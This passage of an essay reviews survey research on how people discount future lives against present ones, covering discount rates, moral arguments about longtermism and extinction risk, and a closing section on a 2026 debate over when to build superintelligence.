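Law et al. also asked everyone the reverse question, holding the future program at 50% and varying the chance of saving the present person. This version kept about 358 of the 489 people in the first study, because even someone who strongly favours the present will choose the future life when the present person has no chance of being saved. The average switching point was 36.5%, which gives a future life a weight of 0.73. With ten future lives, the average was 42.7%, or a weight of about 0.09 per life.

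The researchers' statistical models used the choices of all respondents, including those who never switched. In these models, a typical respondent would be evenly split if one life in 100 years had a weight of roughly 0.65, whichever end the question starts from. That corresponds to a discount of about 0.4% a year, which is more than the averages suggest but far below the Maryland rate. The stated odds may not explain the whole difference, because the Maryland survey also offered much larger numbers of lives. A clean test would put the same question to two groups and give the odds to only one.

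People who care little about the future may also use doubt as an excuse, convincing themselves that nothing can be done for it. Law et al. tested both whether doubt reduces concern and whether lack of concern increases doubt. In an experiment with 1,803 people, some read that experts are at best 90% certain that present efforts can reduce future risks, and others read that the figure is 10%. The first group ended up about 33 points more certain than the second, but their sense of moral obligation to future people was only about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Doubt therefore seems to reduce concern, but only slightly.

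In the reverse experiment, 1,098 people completed either an exercise promoting concern for future generations or a neutral one. The exercise promoting concern did not make people more certain that their efforts would work. Law et al. take this as evidence that doubt is a cause of low concern rather than an excuse for it. This evidence is weak because the exercise raised agreement with longtermism by only about 4 points out of 100, so any effect on certainty could have been too small to detect.

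People may not accept the odds they are given, either. In an earlier experiment with 960 people, those who read that experts were at best 10% certain reported an average certainty of 39%, and those who read 90% reported 72%. Respondents choosing between lives may also have adjusted the odds. If they treated a stated 58.4% chance as 50%, doubt would explain the entire discount on a single future life. To explain the discount with ten lives at stake, they would have had to treat 51.8% as 5%.

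## Whether these figures should guide longtermist and existential-risk priorities

Even a perfectly measured discount rate would only describe what people prefer. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a government or a charity should act on it.

### Public preferences and moral weight

Cropper and colleagues thought their findings should affect policy. They considered the economic case for discounting lives at the same rate as costs sound independently of the survey, and were reassured that the public seemed to agree. This position has democratic appeal because regulators spend other people's money, and an agency that ignores the public's views on trading lives now against lives later replaces the voters' values with its own. But Cropper and Portney cautioned in their article for Resources for the Future that some of the answers were partly selfish, and that people might doubt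 whether such answers are a valid basis for social decisions.

Parfit called this the Argument from Democracy. He thought it addressed whether a government should override voters who care less about the further future, but not whether those voters are right to care less. If most voters cared nothing about foreigners, their government might have to respect that in its budget, but a foreigner's death would be no less bad. Parfit believed that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". Distance in time roughly correlates with things that do matter, such as uncertainty, but he thought the correlation too rough to justify a discount rate.

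Most moral philosophers now agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero or close to it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assume a zero rate in their case for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's biggest decisions.

Revesz and Shahabian (2011), in *Climate Change and Future Generations*, apply the distinction between what people do and what they should do to the formula economists commonly use:

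d = ρ + θg

Here d is the discount rate, ρ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Growth reduces the value of an extra dollar to richer people but not the importance of their deaths, so only ρ applies directly to lives. But survey rates combine ρ with other motives, such as doubt about the program. Revesz and Shahabian consider it ethically indefensible to discount people's interests merely because they live later, so in their view even a survey that isolated ρ would not justify doing so.

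Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that the philosophers' consensus neglects agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting, like a parent's reason to favour their own child. If our ties to later generations weaken with distance, we may be entitled to give those generations less weight, even though their lives are worth just as much. Parfit had objected that weaker ties are no reason to discount grave harms, and that they would make the discount rate fall over time. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing. The surveys did find falling rates, but closeness to the beneficiaries made little difference in Chapman's survey, which is hard to explain if weakening ties were the reason.

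### What the rates imply over very long periods

The median discount rate for a 100-year delay in the Maryland survey was 3.8%. If that rate stayed constant, a life 500 years from now would have e^(−19), or about 1 in 180 million, of the weight of a present life. The weights of all future years add up to 1/0.038, or about 26, so if the same number of lives were at stake every year, the whole future would count as much as 26 years of undiscounted lives.

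The hyperbola that Cropper and her co-authors fitted gives a life in year T a weight of T^(−0.8), which is about 1 in 144 after 500 years. The weights from year 1 to year T add up to 5 × (T^0.2 − 1), which is about 74 when T is a million.

| Discounting rule | Lives in 500 years equal to one now | Total weight of the future, in years of present lives | Share of that total from the first 100 years |
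|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3.8% | about 180 million | 26 | 98% |
| Constant 2.0% | about 22,000 | 50 | 86% |
| Fitted hyperbola, to year 1,000,000 | 144 | 74 | 10% |
| No discounting, to year 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

The 2.0% row, which uses the Polish rate for a 150-year delay, shows that halving a constant rate only doubles the total. Any constant rate also limits the total value of the future, however long the future lasts. The hyperbola has no such limit, and its total reaches about 310 over a billion years. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the choice of rate for the value of the future as a whole. However, nine-tenths of the hyperbola's 74 years comes from after year 100, where the American surveys have no data.

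The lack of a ceiling also depends on the exponent being below 1. With an exponent of 1.2, everything from year 1 onwards would be worth at most 5 years in total. The fitted exponents have a mean of 0.80 and an equally large standard deviation, which implies that about 40% of people have exponents above 1, so the curve does not represent a single public view of the far future.

The SoGive and Rethink Priorities survey, which SoGive commissioned to help it compare charities, gives some evidence about a delay of 500 years. Its largest offers were 1,000 and 1,000,000 later lives for one present life. Someone with a constant discount rate of 3.8% would reject both offers, while someone on the fitted hyperbola would accept both. SoGive classed 218 of the 502 respondents as leaning longtermist because they accepted both, and only 91 as consistently favouring the present. The other 193 fell in between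 or gave answers that were hard to interpret. This pattern fits the hyperbola much better than the constant rate.

But the label "longtermist" is generous for someone who might need several hundred future lives to make up for one present life. Of the 218 respondents given that label, 81 preferred the present person when the choice was one life against one. Counting those 81 on the other side would change the split from 218 against 91 to 137 against 172, though SoGive treated that regrouping as speculative. The sample was also younger than the British population.

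Longtermism doesn't strictly require a discount rate of zero. A constant rate of 0.01% would make the future worth 10,000 years of present lives, which may be enough to support many longtermist conclusions. The Maryland rate is 380 times as high.

Some decisions don't depend on the discount rate. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord looks for comparisons that people can accept whatever their view of discounting. Suppose one project raises humanity's chance of surviving this year by 1%, and another permanently makes every later year 0.5% better. The first adds about twice as much expected value in every future year, so it is better under any set of positive weights. Discount rates matter much more when the alternative is helping people today.

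### Saving people and creating people

In the two-program question, the later people will exist whichever program the respondent chooses, but without Program B they will die of pollution. Extinction would also prevent later people from being born, and a discount rate for saving lives doesn't show whether a respondent regards that as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Someone who holds this view could give a death in 2526 the same weight as a death today and still see no loss in people never existing.

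The public seems undecided about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans this question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Yet 78% of them said human extinction would be bad.

To find out why, the researchers adapted one of Parfit's thought experiments. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Someone who mainly counts deaths should pick the first difference, while someone who mainly cares about the lost future should pick the second. The researchers describe picking the second as finding extinction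 uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | UK, share finding extinction uniquely bad | US, share finding extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors eventually reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries. This looks like a framing effect, but the reminder also told participants that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, which some in the basic version may have doubted. The utopia version changes the trade-off itself by making the future better. The sterility version comes closest to separating the loss of future people from present deaths, and most participants still didn't find the total loss uniquely bad. Many may have been counting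 the people who could no longer have children.

Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. The sample is tiny, but the gap between this group and the public suggests that the people most committed to this work start from a different judgment about extinction.

A rough calculation shows that the way people discount future lives could determine which difference is greater. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 130 million are born each year. The first difference, between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people, is 6.6 billion lives. The second, between killing 80% and killing everyone, is another 1.6 billion lives plus everyone who would have been born later. If each lost birth counts as a lost life, the later people add 3.4 billion at the constant 3.8% rate. The second difference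 is then about 5 billion, which is smaller than the first. With the hyperbola, the later people add 9.6 billion over a million years, which makes the second difference greater. (This ignores births lost while the population recovers.) If lost births count for nothing, the first difference is greater at any discount rate. Someone could therefore give the majority answer, that the first difference is greater, because they discount steeply, because they don't count unborn people, or because they didn't think about the long-term future.

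### Concern and equal weight

People tend to express more concern for future people when asked abstract questions than when asked about trade-offs. In the SoGive survey, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.63 for the statement that future generations are equal in moral importance to people already alive, and 5.02 for the statement that we should morally prioritize people in need now over those yet to be born, so people tended to agree with both.

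SoGive suspected that people were agreeing with any statement that sounded reasonable. But someone may consistently think all people equally important and still help those whose needs are certain and urgent. A follow-up with a nationally representative British sample of 500 again found stronger agreement with putting present people first. It also cast doubt on how useful such answers are for choosing charities. People who agreed more strongly that future generations matter equally said they were more likely to give to climate charities (a correlation of 0.23), but the link with giving to global poverty charities was almost as strong (0.21). The belief seems to go with general generosity more than with a preference for helping future people.

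*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 3,876 Americans and defines a generation as 25 years. On average, participants thought collective decisions should take account of about 10 future generations. In The Conversation in 2026, Law and Syropoulos reported newer surveys in which Americans extended at least some moral concern to about 28 generations, or 700 years. People asked to guess the average American's answer put it at 21 generations.

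People could truthfully say they feel some concern for future lives even if they give those lives very little weight, such as the weight of about 1 in 190 that the fitted hyperbola gives a life in 700 years. Concern also varied widely around the average. In the 2025 studies, about a fifth of participants cared fairly evenly about near and distant generations, and their concern extended much further into the future than other participants' did.

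When Law and colleagues asked people to divide 100 points of concern between the present generation and the next 100 generations, the present received more than half on average. An even split would have given it about one point. Presenting the later generations in groups of five may have exaggerated the imbalance, but even an equal split between the present and each group would have given the present only about five points.

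### What governments may spend

Public preferences can serve as a limit on government policy without being treated as moral truths. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a prominent longtermist argument is too demanding for democratic governments to base policy on. It implies that, because losing an enormous future would outweigh almost everything else, humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They propose instead that governments fund measures that pass ordinary cost-benefit analysis, plus whatever extra their citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

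The first part does not depend on how we value future lives, because cutting the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by 1 in 10,000 saves an expected 34,000 people who are already alive. It does depend on an agency putting a substantial value on preventing a death, which the EPA has stopped doing.

The second part depends on what people would pay, and their answers about extinction depend as much on how the question is asked as their answers about discounting do. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. The median respondent wanted to spend 11% of global income on it. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare,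 poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Discounting can't be the whole reason for this low ranking. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, or about 400 million expected deaths at today's population, not counting later generations. The median respondent also said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to become the top priority. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply an event's probability by its consequences, but the training changed neither the required probability nor the priority people gave to extinction. Some respondents may doubt that spending would help much, even though 92% said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

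### The surveys as an explanation of neglect

Other researchers use survey evidence mainly to explain why the far future gets so little attention. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people's focus on immediate deaths may partly explain low spending on existential risk, but they doubt that participants' answers reflect considered views. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports 15 studies in which future generations received less moral concern than present-day groups that already receive little, including human outgroups, animals and plants.

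On this reading, low concern is a problem to correct, and it seems possible to shift. When Law and colleagues had people imagine preventing a future injury and reflect on arguments for caring about future people, their concern extended further into the future. But these interventions push people only toward more concern for the future. A reminder to think about the catastrophe's victims might have moved Schubert's participants the other way, so a change after prompting doesn't prove that the prompted answer is more considered.

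Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer an explanation in which people aren't making a mistake. In their economic model, people can offset the risk of their own death by having children, but they can't offset the risk that everyone dies. Extinction risk therefore always adds to the discount rate, and people who take it more seriously have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. The effect looks too small to explain the survey rates. A 5% risk over a century adds only about 0.05% a year, and if that were the only discounting, the future would be worth nearly 2,000 years of present lives.

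How much the public cares about future lives became an issue in a 2026 debate over when to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people already alive. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and concluded that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The preface explains that the analysis leaves out the goal of minimizing existential risk and that an overall judgment would have to include other factors.

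In the online debate, one side held that ordinary people care strongly about humanity's future, even if inconsistently. The other replied that this concern is too weak to override people's interest in whether they will develop Alzheimer's or their parents will die. It cited how people save, falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions, and Schubert's finding that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad.

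Most of this evidence is indirect. People save largely for their own lives, they have fewer children for many reasons, and emissions can rise even when people care, because each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world benefits. Schubert's basic result supports the argument more directly. However, large majorities found extinction uniquely bad when the alternative was a utopia, and a very good future is what many advocates of superintelligence hope for. Those participants didn't have to give anything up for that future. Neither Schubert's experiments nor the discounting surveys asked people to choose between longer lives for themselves and their parents and a better chance that humanity survives.
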